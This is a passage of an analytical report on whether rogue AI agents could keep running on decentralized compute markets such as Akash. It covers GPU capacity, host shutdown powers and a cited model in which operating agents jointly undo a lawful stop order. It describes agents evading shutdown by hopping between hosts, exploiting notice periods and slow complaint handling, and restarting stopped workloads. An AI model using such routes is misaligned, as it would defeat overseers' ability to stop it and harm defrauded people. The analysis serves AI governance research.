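They also disagreed about how much a surviving agent would harm everyone else. Ngo argued that a world able to agree to slow AI development could also restrict rogue agents. Greenblatt thought powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow development about 20% less likely to work. If so, such agents could do harm without catching up with the leading companies, by making those companies unwilling to pause.

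Developments since then support both sides of the argument. A fugitive agent would now find it harder to keep pace with the leading AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about four and a half times during 2025. But a small amount of hardware has probably become easier to find. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so the amount outside the five giants has grown even though its share has shrunk.

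Agents have also become more capable. If the length of the tasks they can complete has kept doubling every seven months, the rate METR measured, it is now about 20 times what it was in mid-2024. Researchers have begun to test the relevant skills directly. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, does this by breaking self-replication into its component abilities.

Official checks on buyers have not advanced as some people expected. Heim and colleagues built their case study around a US executive order that was starting to make cloud companies identify foreign customers, but the order was in effect only from October 2023 to January 2025 (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Ngo may still be right that governments could stop agents from paying for computers if they tried hard enough, but they have had more than two years to do so and the market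 is still unrestricted.

### When one more refuge matters

The argument that agents could use other hosts instead holds only if removing an agent from those hosts is about as hard as removing it from the decentralized networks. If an agent has 20 possible hosts, and 19 would remove it within a day of a complaint while one would take a month, the slow host adds little to the agent's choices but extends its longest stay from a day to a month. Counting the alternatives, as the table of operators does, therefore can't settle whether the networks matter.

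A single copy of an agent may be no harder to shut down on a decentralized network than on a small commercial cloud, because each host can usually act quickly. The networks do look harder to police in one respect. A cloud company can close a customer's account and stop everything the customer is running, but a decentralized market may have no such account, so an agent with leases from ten hosts loses all ten only if every host acts.

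Agents on hijacked computers can be even harder to shut down. Akamai, an internet security company, found malware on AI servers that communicates from machine to machine, so defenders have no single address to block. But the owner of a hijacked server wants the intruder gone and may notice that an expensive GPU is busy. A host on a decentralized network has agreed to the work and earns money from it, so it has a reason to leave an agent alone if the agent pays on time.

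The argument that rogue agents could simply use other hosts also weakens as governments get better at policing those hosts. As long as anyone can rent powerful machines from ordinary companies without showing identification, closing the decentralized networks would hinder a rogue agent only slightly. If those companies began to check every customer, the agents they turned away would have a much stronger reason to use a permissionless network. Heim and colleagues warned of a similar shift between countries, in which AI work could move to places with looser rules if only some governments supervised their cloud companies.

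## The case that decentralization makes AI safer

Defenders of decentralization worry about who controls the ability to shut AI down, which both earlier views treat as a safeguard. They argue that a company or government that can stop a harmful AI system can also stop, censor or take over a useful one, and that central control gives attackers a single target. They conclude that spreading AI across many owners removes more danger than it creates.

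### Long's case for training models collectively

Long (2024) made this argument about training in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, a workshop paper at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He has a stake in the argument because he works for Pluralis Research, which is developing the method he recommends. In Pluralis' *A Third Path*, he calls his decision to pursue the method irrational in hindsight but says the potential benefits justified an attempt.

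Under his proposal, many independent owners train one large model together over the internet, and each receives a share proportional to the computing power they contributed. The weights stay split among the owners' machines. Anyone who wants answers from the model needs credentials, which the owners can sell.

Long argues first that such a network could outgrow any single company, because payment attracts far more hardware than volunteering does. Folding@home, a volunteer science project, peaked in 2020 at less than a hundredth of the computing power of the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining, which pays, drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022, roughly 70 times as much electricity as those H100s would use. Bitcoin does show that people will supply a great deal of hardware for money, but its specialised machines can't train AI models and barely need to exchange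 data with one another. A network would also now have to be larger to outgrow every company, since OpenAI alone uses about five times as much computing power as those 350,000 H100s provide.

Long is also concerned about the power of the companies that make the models. If a few models tutor most schoolchildren, their makers will influence what those children believe, including about oligopolies. Long thinks shared ownership would dilute this power. He thinks it would also reduce the pressure to race, because companies would do better by pooling their hardware than by competing. This incentive to pool depends on the network being larger than its rivals. Long accepts that big companies could join and that members with more hardware would have more influence. If the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips all joined, the shares could end up about as concentrated as the chips are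 now.

Long makes a similar point about countries. Most people who use a leading model live outside the country whose government regulates it, and few countries can afford to train their own. This is a fair complaint. A small country could contribute some computers and get a say in the model's design, and even a small say would be more than most countries have now.

Long also expects collective training to be open, with the data and methods known to everyone, so users could check for dangerous behaviour that someone had planted. His claim that this would remove the entire category of risk is too strong, because knowing what went into a model doesn't reveal everything it learned. Long also warns that malicious participants could alter a model's behaviour by submitting false training updates.

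Finally, nobody could take a copy of the whole model. If this worked, it would be an advantage over open-weight models, which anyone can retrain to remove their safeguards. The owners of a collective model would have to agree to any change. Long requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing power than training the model from scratch, but he leaves the technical details to later work.

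He contrasts these benefits with what he calls the No-Off problem. A few people can order a company to unplug its servers, but a collectively run model keeps working as long as enough machines to hold it stay online. Stopping it therefore requires the participants to withdraw at about the same time and give up their income, and a sufficiently persuasive model could recruit replacements.

Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could stop a dangerous training run by joining it and ruining it with bad updates. This is possible if the network only spot-checks work and confiscates cheaters' deposits, because someone with enough money can afford to lose the deposits. If the network could check all work efficiently, this method would fail, and Long says that physically disrupting communications might be the only option left. He describes no equivalent method for stopping a model that has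 finished training.

Long calls the No-Off problem the core risk of his proposal but still concludes that overall risk would fall, without weighing the two sides. More openness and a fairer distribution of power don't obviously outweigh even a small chance of a catastrophe that nobody can stop. They might if concentrated power could lead to a comparable catastrophe, which is possible, but Long doesn't show this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* is more cautious, listing the reduction of harmful concentrations of power as a potential benefit and the loss of "shutdownability" as a risk.

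### From training a model to running an agent

Long's argument about scale matters much less for agents, because an agent needs a model that someone has already trained. The argument about power applies in part. The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off its users but still decided how to train it, and changing the host gives nobody else a say in that decision.

The argument from openness hardly applies to individual agents. The public could learn about a model from published training data, but not what a particular agent was doing with it. Akash's blockchain doesn't record what agents do either.

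Today's compute markets lack the safeguard against copying, since tenants can run open weights that anyone may copy and retrain. If someone built it, agents might become easier to stop than they are now, because an agent that relied on a collective model couldn't take the model to another network. The owners could cut the agent off together if the system let them cancel its credentials, but Long doesn't say whether it would.

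The No-Off problem is less severe when an agent and its model run on one rented machine, because a single host can end the lease. Pooled inference, which spreads one model over several owners' machines, is closer to what Long fears.

### Protection from censors and attackers

The argument about power is more persuasive for agents in everyday use than for training. Suppose an opposition group uses an agent to translate and publish news. If the agent runs in an ordinary cloud, a hostile government can silence it by pressuring one company, but on a decentralized market the government would have to find and pressure each new host. Allen and colleagues note that blockchain payment systems can treat an agent's transactions the same as a person's, and that this neutrality is useful wherever someone might suppress payments.

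But regulators rely on the same concentration that makes censorship easy. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) proposes a method for training models on ordinary consumer hardware. It presents decentralized training as a way to counter that concentration by letting networks of smaller actors train capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this lack of a central point of control a "no off-switch problem".

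Concentration also makes physical attacks more damaging. Drone strikes hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and six months later Amazon said it could not restart several of them, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently.

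Akash used the attacks to promote Homenode, a programme that pays people to contribute graphics processors in their homes. In the company's review of early 2026, Javed argued that if a strike hit the Gulf, machines in Seoul and Frankfurt would keep running and immediately take over the work. Akash had a commercial interest in this claim and was still testing Homenode.

Inference can plausibly continue after a request to one host fails, because the customer can send the request to another host with the same model. Continuing is much less plausible for an agent program on a leased machine that is lost, because the agent's memory is lost with the machine unless someone kept a copy.

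Large clouds can offer the same protection to customers who plan for it. Amazon's customers moved work to its other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Customers were vulnerable if they relied on separate facilities within one region, because the strikes damaged several of them, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Keeping copies far apart therefore protects against bombs regardless of who owns the machines. Decentralized ownership mainly adds protection against the company failing or being pressured. Both kinds of protection work as well for a harmful agent as for a harmless one.

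### When AI agents run the off switch

Central control can also fail without an outside attack. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, November 2026) warns that the AI agents operating an off switch may together defeat a lawful order to stop. The paper defines capture as the authorities losing a control they need, such as the ability to stop a workload, with no independent way to regain it.

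Their example is a military computing system during an emergency, just after the government has stopped a high-risk workload. Five agents are still running: a command planner, a cloud scheduler, a cyber-defence agent, an identity manager and a continuity controller, which restarts services that have stopped. Four offices have each approved one emergency measure. These measures expand the command roster, let the scheduler decide which workloads are critical, make temporary powers renewable, and let the cyber-defence agent flag suspicious officials without approval.

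The workload can come back in two ways. In the first, the scheduler labels it critical and creates a standby copy. The stop order covers only copies that existed when the government issued it, so the continuity controller can start the new one. In the second, the planner labels the workload critical, and the cyber-defence agent flags the official who gave the order because that official isn't on the emergency roster. The flag voids the order, and the controller restarts the original.

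No single agent can restart the workload from the starting position, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of the five agents can, counting single agents as groups. Seven of the 16 possible combinations of emergency measures make a restart possible, although no single measure does. A second stop order works only temporarily, because the controller can restart the workload again. Sahoo and Shenk find that the authorities must either remove the controller's power to restart things or record the stop somewhere the agents can't alter, in a form that also covers later copies. With the second remedy, if a fault cuts the controller off from the record, it has to refuse restarts, including legitimate ones.

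The model rests on strong assumptions. Its agents follow fixed rules and don't learn, plan or scheme. Sahoo and Shenk say they assume that flagging an official automatically voids that official's orders. Controllers that restart stopped services, by contrast, are common in real systems. Nobody in the model can cut the power, but somebody in a real data centre probably could, so Sahoo and Shenk claim to have found only a possible first step towards capture.

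They also don't argue for decentralized networks, so using their result to support such networks is an inference. It has some force because, if thousands of hosts each control their own power switch, agents that take over one company's control system can't override them all.

Other parts of their analysis count against the inference. They show that dividing the same permissions among more agents doesn't reduce what the agents can do together unless the rules also restrict who may do what, for example by preventing one agent from both requesting and approving an action. They warn that using several providers is no guarantee either, because the providers may depend on the same supplier. A decentralized market also makes their first route easier. A host can stop an agent only on its own machine, and the tenant can start a new copy with another host. To stop every copy, all the hosts would have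 to obey a shared record, which is a form of central control.

### One network, two orders

Defenders of decentralization would want a network with hosts in 40 countries to refuse a hostile government's order to remove an agent that publishes banned news. They would also want the same network to obey an order from a court in another country to remove an agent that is emptying people's bank accounts.

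Software can't do this by examining the orders. It can check who signed them, but both signatures may be genuine, and both orders may describe the agent as a criminal. Someone has to judge what the agent is doing. If a network leaves no one able to act on that judgement, it protects both agents. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes this outcome as censorship resistance built against states and corporations and then "turned to resist everyone".

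Orders from the agent's own operator are easier to handle. The operator can keep a copy of the key that controls the agent's leases, and the network can accept commands only from that key. The operator can then still remove the news agent through the network while the government can't, so resisting censorship doesn't require operators to give up control. The arrangement fails if the government can threaten the operator, or if the agent has opened other leases with keys of its own. It also does nothing about a thief who is happy with what the agent is doing.

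Outsiders need some power to intervene in that case. A network could let a panel of institutions from different countries order removals by vote. Suppose a removal needs *k* signatures, the hostile government controls *c* members, and *h* members would recognise real harm and sign in time. The panel can both resist censorship and stop real harm only if *c* < *k* ≤ *h*. With nine members and five signatures required, a government that controls three can't remove the news agent, while thefts in many countries would probably persuade at least five members to act. But attacks on one country's hospitals might persuade only two or three in time, and an alliance of governments might control five. Requiring more signatures protects better against censorship but makes harmful agents harder to stop.

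People would also have reason to seek control of a panel like this. Sahoo and Shenk warn that an effective means of stopping AI gives more power to whoever controls it, and that a ruler who already dominates a country's other institutions could use it to escape their checks. They recommend dividing the power among several bodies, but accept that this would only reduce the danger.

Vitalik Buterin, a prominent advocate of decentralization, has proposed a much broader off switch. His essay *d/acc* (2025) calls for faster progress on technologies that help people defend themselves, developed in a decentralized and democratic way. If legal liability proved too weak to control AI, he would support a global "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, Bitcoinist reports. The most powerful AI machines would need new signatures from several international bodies every week, and withholding them could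 cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. A government could hardly use such a broad pause to silence one news agent, which answers part of the worry about abuse. For the same reason, it would be a poor way to stop one thieving agent, and an agent on a home computer could keep running during the pause.

*TRUST* (2026) proposes checking an agent's actions instead of removing the agent. The agent would need approval from a decentralized network of auditors before each sensitive operation, and the auditors could let the news agent publish but refuse the thefts. However, a thief can leave the check out of the agent's program. The auditors could then prevent the thefts only if banks refused any transfer the auditors hadn't approved, and even then the agent would still be running.

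## How much AI the networks can run

Whether decentralized networks can keep an agent running despite attempts to shut it down depends first on how much hardware they have. Published figures range from a few hundred GPUs on one network to several hundred thousand on another, partly because networks use different counting methods.

### Four ways to count GPUs

A host registers a GPU by telling the network that it has one. The GPU is verified once a test or an auditor confirms that it exists and is the model the host described. It is online while it is connected and able to work, and free if it is online and nobody is renting it.

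Suppose a host registers ten cards. A test finds that two are cheaper than the host described, three more are switched off, and tenants are using four of the other five. The network could truthfully publish a total of ten, eight, five or one, but only the one free card matters to an agent looking for somewhere to run.

Akash's figures are fairly informative because its public data service reports whether each host is online and how many of its GPUs are active, pending or available. The sample entry in its documentation shows a host with a single RTX 4060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, which nobody was renting. Akash has been weaker at verifying hosts. Auditors could vouch for them, but Akash Network acknowledged in 2026 that tenants had no trustworthy signal on the blockchain of a host's quality or authenticity. Its engineers built a new verification system that spring to provide one.

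### Akash's shrinking supply

Akash has lost more than half of its GPUs since late 2024.

| Period | Online | In use | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 645 | 427 | 218 |
| October to December 2025 | 587 | about 197 | about 390 |
| January to March 2026 (average) | about 250 | 84 | about 166 |
| 23 June 2026 | 249 | 119 | 130 |

The 2024 figures come from Akash Network's live counter. The June 2026 figures come from *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investment analysis that took them from Akash's data service. It reports 61 active hosts. The figure of 587 comes from Crypto AI Tracker's *Akash Network* (2026) and was already down 16% from the previous quarter.

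Akash's reported capacity for early 2026 should be about 250 GPUs, not 334. The higher figure appears in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarises a report by Messari, a cryptocurrency research firm. The article says that capacity fell by 57.5% to 334 GPUs, with 84 in use and a utilization rate of 33.7%. But a fall of 57.5% from 587 leaves about 250, and 84 is 33.7% of 250. The 334 probably counts the 84 GPUs in use twice, since 250 plus 84 is 334. The corrected figure also matches the 249 that Akash's own service showed in June.

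Akash's supporters often quote a much higher number. According to *PIP3.5*, an Akash Network funding proposal from early 2026, Overclock Labs, the main company behind Akash, had brought more than 1,100 high-end GPUs to the network. But this is a running total of every card ever attracted by a series of subsidy programmes, which pay hosts from a community fund that token holders control by vote. Many of the contracts were about to expire, and the proposal warned that the network would lose the GPUs without renewals. Most of the 1,100 must have gone by June, when the network had only 249 GPUs of all kinds. The "1,000+ GPUs" that Javed listed among Akash's milestones in *2025 Year in Review* is probably a similar total, since none of the counts in the table comes near it.

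Token holders approved the proposal, which set aside $1.67 million to keep 120 data-centre GPUs with enough memory for large models (24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s) for a year. They make up nearly half of Akash's GPU supply. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) reports that tenants used 72% of this subsidised capacity in May and projects 85% for June. If the projection was right, about 102 of the 119 GPUs in use on 23 June were subsidised, and tenants were using only about 17 of the other 129.

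Of the 130 idle GPUs, only about 18 would have been subsidised data-centre cards, or 34 if use had stayed at May's level. A few unsubsidised hosts may also have had good cards to spare, but much of the rest was probably consumer hardware.

Even a GPU that appears to be free may be hard to rent. In *Akash Network*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis report finding no H100 or H200 they could rent on Akash. They then requested several consumer cards, and gave up after a few hours without a bid for an RTX 4090. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". That is too harsh as a general verdict, because Messari counted 43,540 new leases in the first quarter of 2026. But the test is a good reason to treat the free column in the table as a maximum.

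### What customers spend

Revenue can be used to check these counts, since a busy GPU should earn money. Akash announced in early 2026 that customers had spent $5 million on computing since the network began. Its lease revenue that quarter was only $253,250.

Customers spent a total of $5.03 million on Akash Network through the first quarter of 2026. That includes $1.62 million through 2024, according to Akash's review of that year, and $3.15 million in 2025. Spending in the first quarter of 2026 is more useful here because it reflects the network's recent size. It averaged about $2,800 a day, enough to rent 59 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour each. Revenue that quarter was down 45% from the previous one and far below the peak of more than $13,000 a day that Javed reported for February 2025.

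The AI cloud company CoreWeave took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold-out capacity as revenue more than doubles* (2026). That is about ten thousand times Akash's revenue in the first quarter.

Akash's business has since recovered somewhat. The subsidised cards cost the community fund about $4,570 a day. Before fees, they brought in $2,297 a day in February 2026, about half their cost, and $4,950 a day in May, slightly more than their cost. Some of this hardware might stay on the network without a subsidy if rental prices remain high.

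AI agents may well be using Akash, but its 2025 figures don't show it. Tenants created 3.1 million deployments that year, more than five times as many as in 2024, while the number running at the end of the year fell by 69%. Javed interpreted this as a sign that agents were becoming major customers, renting machines for brief tasks and then releasing them. But new leases grew by only 2%, to about 126,000, and a deployment runs nothing until a host has won the lease, so most of the extra deployments never ran. Akash also suffered a spam attack in March 2025, and from September it automatically closed any free-trial deployment after 24 hours.

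Leases are short, at about 29 hours on average in the first quarter of 2026. This estimate comes from the 43,540 new leases that quarter and the average of 583 active at any moment.

### io.net, Render and Livepeer

io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, according to TXID's *Akash Network pitches the Homenode thesis*. If even a small share of them were free, Akash's figures would hardly matter, because io.net would have about 1,200 times as many GPUs. TXID calls the network's utilization opaque, however, and a card that passed a check once may since have gone offline.

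Customers probably don't use many of io.net's GPUs. If they rented a tenth of them at 16 cents an hour, the average price on Akash of an RTX 3090, an older gaming card, they would pay about $42 million a year. Own Your Mind, a site that rates cryptocurrency projects, put the market value of all of io.net's tokens at about $34 million, which would be strangely low for a network with that much revenue. The GPUs could be real but idle, but their owners would still have to pay for electricity and would have little reason to keep them connected unless the network paid them to.

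Such payments also give people a reason to claim GPUs they don't have. In April 2024, io.net found that people had connected large numbers of fake GPUs to its network, and its GPU count fell steeply after it tightened its checks. This is a reason to want independent evidence for the 2026 figure, though it doesn't show that the figure is false.

For other networks, revenue is easier to find than a count of GPUs. Render began as a way for artists to rent GPUs to produce 3D images. Own Your Mind estimates Render's 2025 revenue at about $1 million, based on the tokens the network destroyed as customers paid. That is about a third of Akash's revenue, although Render's tokens were worth about seven times as much in total as Akash's. The value of a network's token is therefore a poor guide to how much computing its customers buy.

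Livepeer, which processes video, collected $257,300 in fees in the first quarter of 2026, almost the same as Akash. About 60% came from AI work, according to Livepeer's *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026). Most of that work generates or alters live video, so the fees are little guide to how many language models the network could run.

### Fitting models onto the idle GPUs

The memory that a model's weights need depends on the number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights, and on how precisely the computer stores each one:

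memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually train models at 16 bits per parameter, but people who run them often compress the weights to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the weights of an open-weight model with a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes, which leaves 140 for the text the model is processing and other overhead.

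Akash's 130 idle GPUs could therefore hold at most 16 copies of such a model, at eight GPUs per copy. The real number would be much lower, because each copy's eight GPUs need to be in the same machine, or in machines with very fast links between them, and Akash's 61 hosts had an average of about two idle GPUs each. The cards also vary greatly, and Akash Network's *GPU Rental Pricing* lists some with as little as 2 gigabytes of memory. If only 18 to 34 of the idle GPUs were large data-centre cards, they could hold two to four copies, and only if enough of them were in the same machine or in machines with fast links.

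Outbidding other customers would help only a little. Someone who took over all 120 subsidised cards could fit 23 copies on them, assuming the A100s are the 80-gigabyte version. The 24 H100s could hold three copies and the 32 A100s four. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so four are enough for one copy, and the 64 H200s could hold 16.

Smaller models are much easier to host. Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that the AkashGuard agent used to diagnose faults, needs 35 gigabytes of memory when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 15 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card with 24 gigabytes.

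| Model size | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware for one copy | Most copies on 130 idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | Eight 80 GB GPUs in one server | 16 |
| 70 billion parameters | 35 GB | Two 24 GB cards in one machine | 65 |
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | One 24 GB card | 130 |

The last column assumes every idle GPU is of the type listed and in the right place. Some larger cards could hold several copies of a small model, while many older cards couldn't hold any.

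One copy of a model can answer many agents at once, so there can be more agents than copies. An agent whose only goal is to keep running needs just one copy, or a share of one. The hardware limits are therefore good evidence that Akash couldn't host large populations of agents with their own trillion-parameter models, but they do little to rule out a single agent, or dozens using a small model.

### How many agents AkashML could serve

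Agents can use AkashML to buy a model's answers instead of renting GPUs. In early 2026, Javed reported that AkashML was processing 1.7 billion tokens a day through the reseller OpenRouter. Tokens here are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, typically short words or parts of longer ones, not cryptocurrency tokens.

The number of agents this could support depends on how often each one calls the model and how much text it sends. Assume that the total includes both the text going in and the replies, as an agent usually sends far more than it receives. Then:

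agents = tokens per day ÷ (calls per agent per day × tokens per call)

An agent that watches a website might call the model every five minutes and use 5,000 tokens per call, or 1.44 million tokens a day. At that rate, 1.7 billion tokens a day would support about 1,200 such agents. An agent writing software might call the model every 30 seconds and use 20,000 tokens per call, because it has to send the relevant code and a record of its earlier steps. It would use about 58 million tokens a day, so the same total would support only about 30 agents.

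AkashML then grew quickly. In May 2026 it processed a record 6.58 billion tokens in one day, according to AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT’s 17% rally* (2026). Under the same assumptions, that would be enough for about 4,600 of the watching agents or 114 of the programming agents.

These totals measure what customers already use, and most of those customers are presumably ordinary people and businesses. They don't show how much spare capacity AkashML has, though a service that almost quadrupled its output within months could evidently take on a few dozen more agents. Its volume is also modest by current standards. AkashML's 1.7 billion tokens a day come to about 12 billion a week, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) mentions that the research firm's own staff used billions of tokens in the week before it was written.

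### Pooling home computers

Enough gaming cards could together provide the memory for a model of any size, but pooled inference is slow because a model normally produces one token at a time and each token has to pass through every machine in turn.

If there are *k* machines and it takes *d* seconds to send data from each one to the next, the model can write at most 1 ÷ (*k* × *d*) tokens a second, even if the calculations take no time. With four machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds, which is plausible for homes in the same part of the world, the limit is five tokens a second, so a 500-token reply would take at least 100 seconds. People have measured similar speeds in practice. In 2023, the developers of Petals, free software for pooled inference, reported speeds of up to six tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model.

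A trillion-parameter model would be much slower. Its 500 gigabytes of weights would fill at least 21 cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. If each card were in a different home, generating one token would take just over a second, and a 500-token reply would take almost nine minutes.

Home internet connections also slow down the reading of long inputs. Llama 3.3 70B passes 8,192 numbers from layer to layer for each token, or about 16 kilobytes at the usual precision. An input of 20,000 tokens therefore becomes about 330 megabytes at each handover between machines, which takes more than two minutes to send on a connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. The machines can keep their results from earlier steps, so later calls send only the new text. But if a machine drops out and no other has a copy of its results, the whole input has to go through again.

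Speculative decoding and data compression can reduce these delays. In speculative decoding, a small model on one machine predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, so one trip around the network may produce several tokens. Pooling is even more practical among machines in one building, where the delay between them is a small fraction of a millisecond.

For now, pooled inference over home connections suits agents whose work isn't urgent. An agent that sends a few emails a day could take nine minutes over each reply, but one trying to break into a computer network while its defenders respond would be at a serious disadvantage at that speed.

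### The 2026 hardware shortage

Demand for AI grew so fast in early 2026 that GPUs became scarce. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand rentals, which customers can start and stop at will, had sold out for every type of GPU. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. When the firm looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had none. Buyers had already reserved all the new capacity due before August or September.

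The shortage continued through the summer. In August, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that prices for its newest chips were reaching new highs, and that older chips were also renting at prices last seen years ago.

These conditions make it harder for an agent to rent GPUs by the hour. According to SemiAnalysis, short-term rentals are often the capacity left over after providers have signed longer contracts, and most large providers prefer customers who commit for at least a year. Akash has moved in the same direction, with Overclock Labs now selling some of the subsidised GPUs through reservations, which leaves fewer on the open market for newcomers. Overclock Labs also dropped a plan to add 32 of Nvidia's newer B200s because they were scarce and expensive.

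Prices on Akash have risen too. Its price list showed an average of $2.73 an hour for an H100 on 25 November 2026, although its home page, *The Open Cloud for AI's Next Frontier*, was still advertising H100s at $1.33 in December. The subsidy programme budgeted $1.50 an hour for its H100s, on 12-month contracts from early 2026. When those contracts end, the hosts will be able to ask for much more. Token holders will then have to raise the subsidy, rely on tenants to pay the higher price, or give up the cards.

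High prices could also bring in new hosts, especially people with gaming computers. TXID estimated that the owner of a $1,999 RTX 5090 might earn $150 to $300 a month from it and spend $50 to $100 of that on electricity, recovering the card's cost in roughly 8 to 18 months. At Akash's November price of 58 cents an hour, a card rented constantly would earn about $420 a month. But few cards would be rented that much if Akash's unsubsidised GPUs are as idle as they appeared in the June figures.

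Homenode, Akash's programme for owners of consumer graphics cards, accepts the RTX 4090 and 5090, which have 24 and 32 gigabytes of memory. If it succeeds, the number of places where an agent could run a 30-billion-parameter model might grow from about a hundred to many thousands. It would not add places to run a trillion-parameter model unless the owners pooled their cards and the agent could tolerate the resulting delays.

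## Who can stop a workload on these networks

An agent that finds a free GPU can use it until someone ends the lease. To stop the agent, someone has to notice that it is doing harm, find the machine it runs on and switch it off. On decentralized networks, the people who notice the harm often can't stop the agent themselves.

### What a host can see and do

On Akash, a workload's host knows more about it than anyone except the tenant. Akash Network's manual gives hosts commands that list every active lease, identify the tenant's wallet, and display the manifest, the file that names the software to run. On an ordinary machine, the host can also read the program's memory. Outsiders see much less. thatguy1466's *Reflexivity Research Proposal* sought funding from Akash's community for reports on the network. A commenter objected that nobody could report on what tenants were running because that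 information "is only shared to the provider" (Akash's word for a host).

According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, the ledger confirms a lease in about six seconds, and the tenant then uploads the manifest, which specifies the program to run. A host can decline to bid for a wallet it recognises, but because it sees the manifest only after the lease has begun, it can reject a program only by ending the lease.

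Akash Network's *Provider Lease Management* explains that closing the lease also terminates the application. Sometimes the ledger shows a lease as closed while the software is still on the machine, so the manual tells hosts to check that the software is gone. An investigator who looked only at the ledger could wrongly conclude that an agent had stopped.

Hosts can also block particular programs, which Akash Network's *Operations* lists as part of routine lease management. To close unwanted leases automatically, a host has to set up a separate signing key, exact rules about what to allow, a transaction log and alerts. Blocking by name works for programs that a host never wants, such as known malware, but it works badly for agents because the same agent program can answer one person's email and defraud another person's customers, depending on its instructions. A host that blocked the agent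 program OpenClaw would also turn away all its honest users.

### Reasons a host might be slow

A host that has promised notice can't close a lease immediately. Notice periods are off by default, according to Akash Network's *Reclamation*, but a host that turns them on offers the same period on every bid. The tenant keeps paying the full rate during the notice period, and the lease can end early only if the tenant closes it or the money runs out. Akash Network's specification makes no exception for abuse. To give notice, a host must also send a special transaction, which version 0.1.1 of Akash's standard command-line tool couldn't do. A host without other software that can send it couldn't even start the notice period, and could stop a harmful agent only by breaking the agreement and shutting down the workload on its own machine.

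Reaching the host may take longer than the shutdown. Akash's new verification scheme, set out by Akash Network in a proposal numbered AEP-86, grades hosts in five levels called Permissionless, Identified, Verified, Established and Trusted. A Permissionless host doesn't have to say who runs it or how to contact them. The suggested deadlines for the other levels get stricter as trust increases:

| Level | Reply to a critical incident | Reply to a standard inquiry |
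|---|---|---|
| Identified | 72 hours | 7 days |
| Verified | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Established | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Trusted | 1 hour | 4 hours |

These deadlines mainly protect tenants. The scheme defines a critical incident as one that affects tenants' workloads or the network's security, and its examples are outages, lost data, security breaches and broken connections. A complaint from a third party whom an agent has defrauded might count only as a standard inquiry. The host must acknowledge the complaint but doesn't have to act on it. An Identified host could take seven days to reply, then give 30 days' notice, and end the lease 37 days after the complaint without breaking either rule.

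The scheme may also discourage removals. To qualify as Established or Trusted, a host needs a lease completion rate of about 98%, and leases that the host terminates count against it. A host with 50 leases in the measurement period could end one, but ending a second would lower its rate to 96%. Hosts give a reason when they close a lease, but none of the four available codes (instability, planned decommissioning, a missing manifest and "unspecified") covers abuse. Removing a fraudulent agent therefore presumably lowers the host's rate as much as ending any other lease.

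Lost rent is usually a weaker deterrent. At Akash's November 2026 price of $2.73 an hour, an average lease of about 29 hours on one H100 brings in about $79. Few hosts would risk a police visit for that amount. But a tenant renting eight H100s for a month pays about $15,700, and a host might want strong evidence before giving that up, especially if it doubts that another tenant would take the whole server.

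A host can remove an agent only from its own machines. Since June 2026, Akash has shown tenants why their leases closed, a change described in Akash Network's *Lease Termination Reasons* (2024). The reason code can read "unspecified", which gives other hosts no warning. Akash Network's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for users of its website, advises tenants whose host has closed a lease to try another host. That is sensible for someone whose software crashed on launch, but a tenant removed for abuse can do the same.

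### Companies that hold accounts

Overclock Labs, the main company behind Akash, has broader power over customers who use its website. The company manages these customers' wallets, and the ledger treats each wallet as the tenant. Whoever signs for the wallet can therefore close all its leases, with every host, in a few transactions. A notice agreement wouldn't delay this, because it binds only the host. Overclock Labs can therefore do to these customers roughly what an ordinary cloud company does when it closes an account.

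Akash Network's *Console Split* reports that card customers account for over 85% of spending through the website. This figure doesn't cover the whole network, since tenants can also use other software. The company has no control over tenants who hold their own keys. Their software, Console Air, has "no gatekeeping layer between the user and the chain", according to the same document. Beauchamp adds that they can run it under their own web address and connect to the chain through their own computers.

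Akash automatically closes free trials after 24 hours, which shows that a central shutdown works technically. But this applies to every trial, whatever the tenant is running, so it is little evidence of how the company would respond to a complaint.

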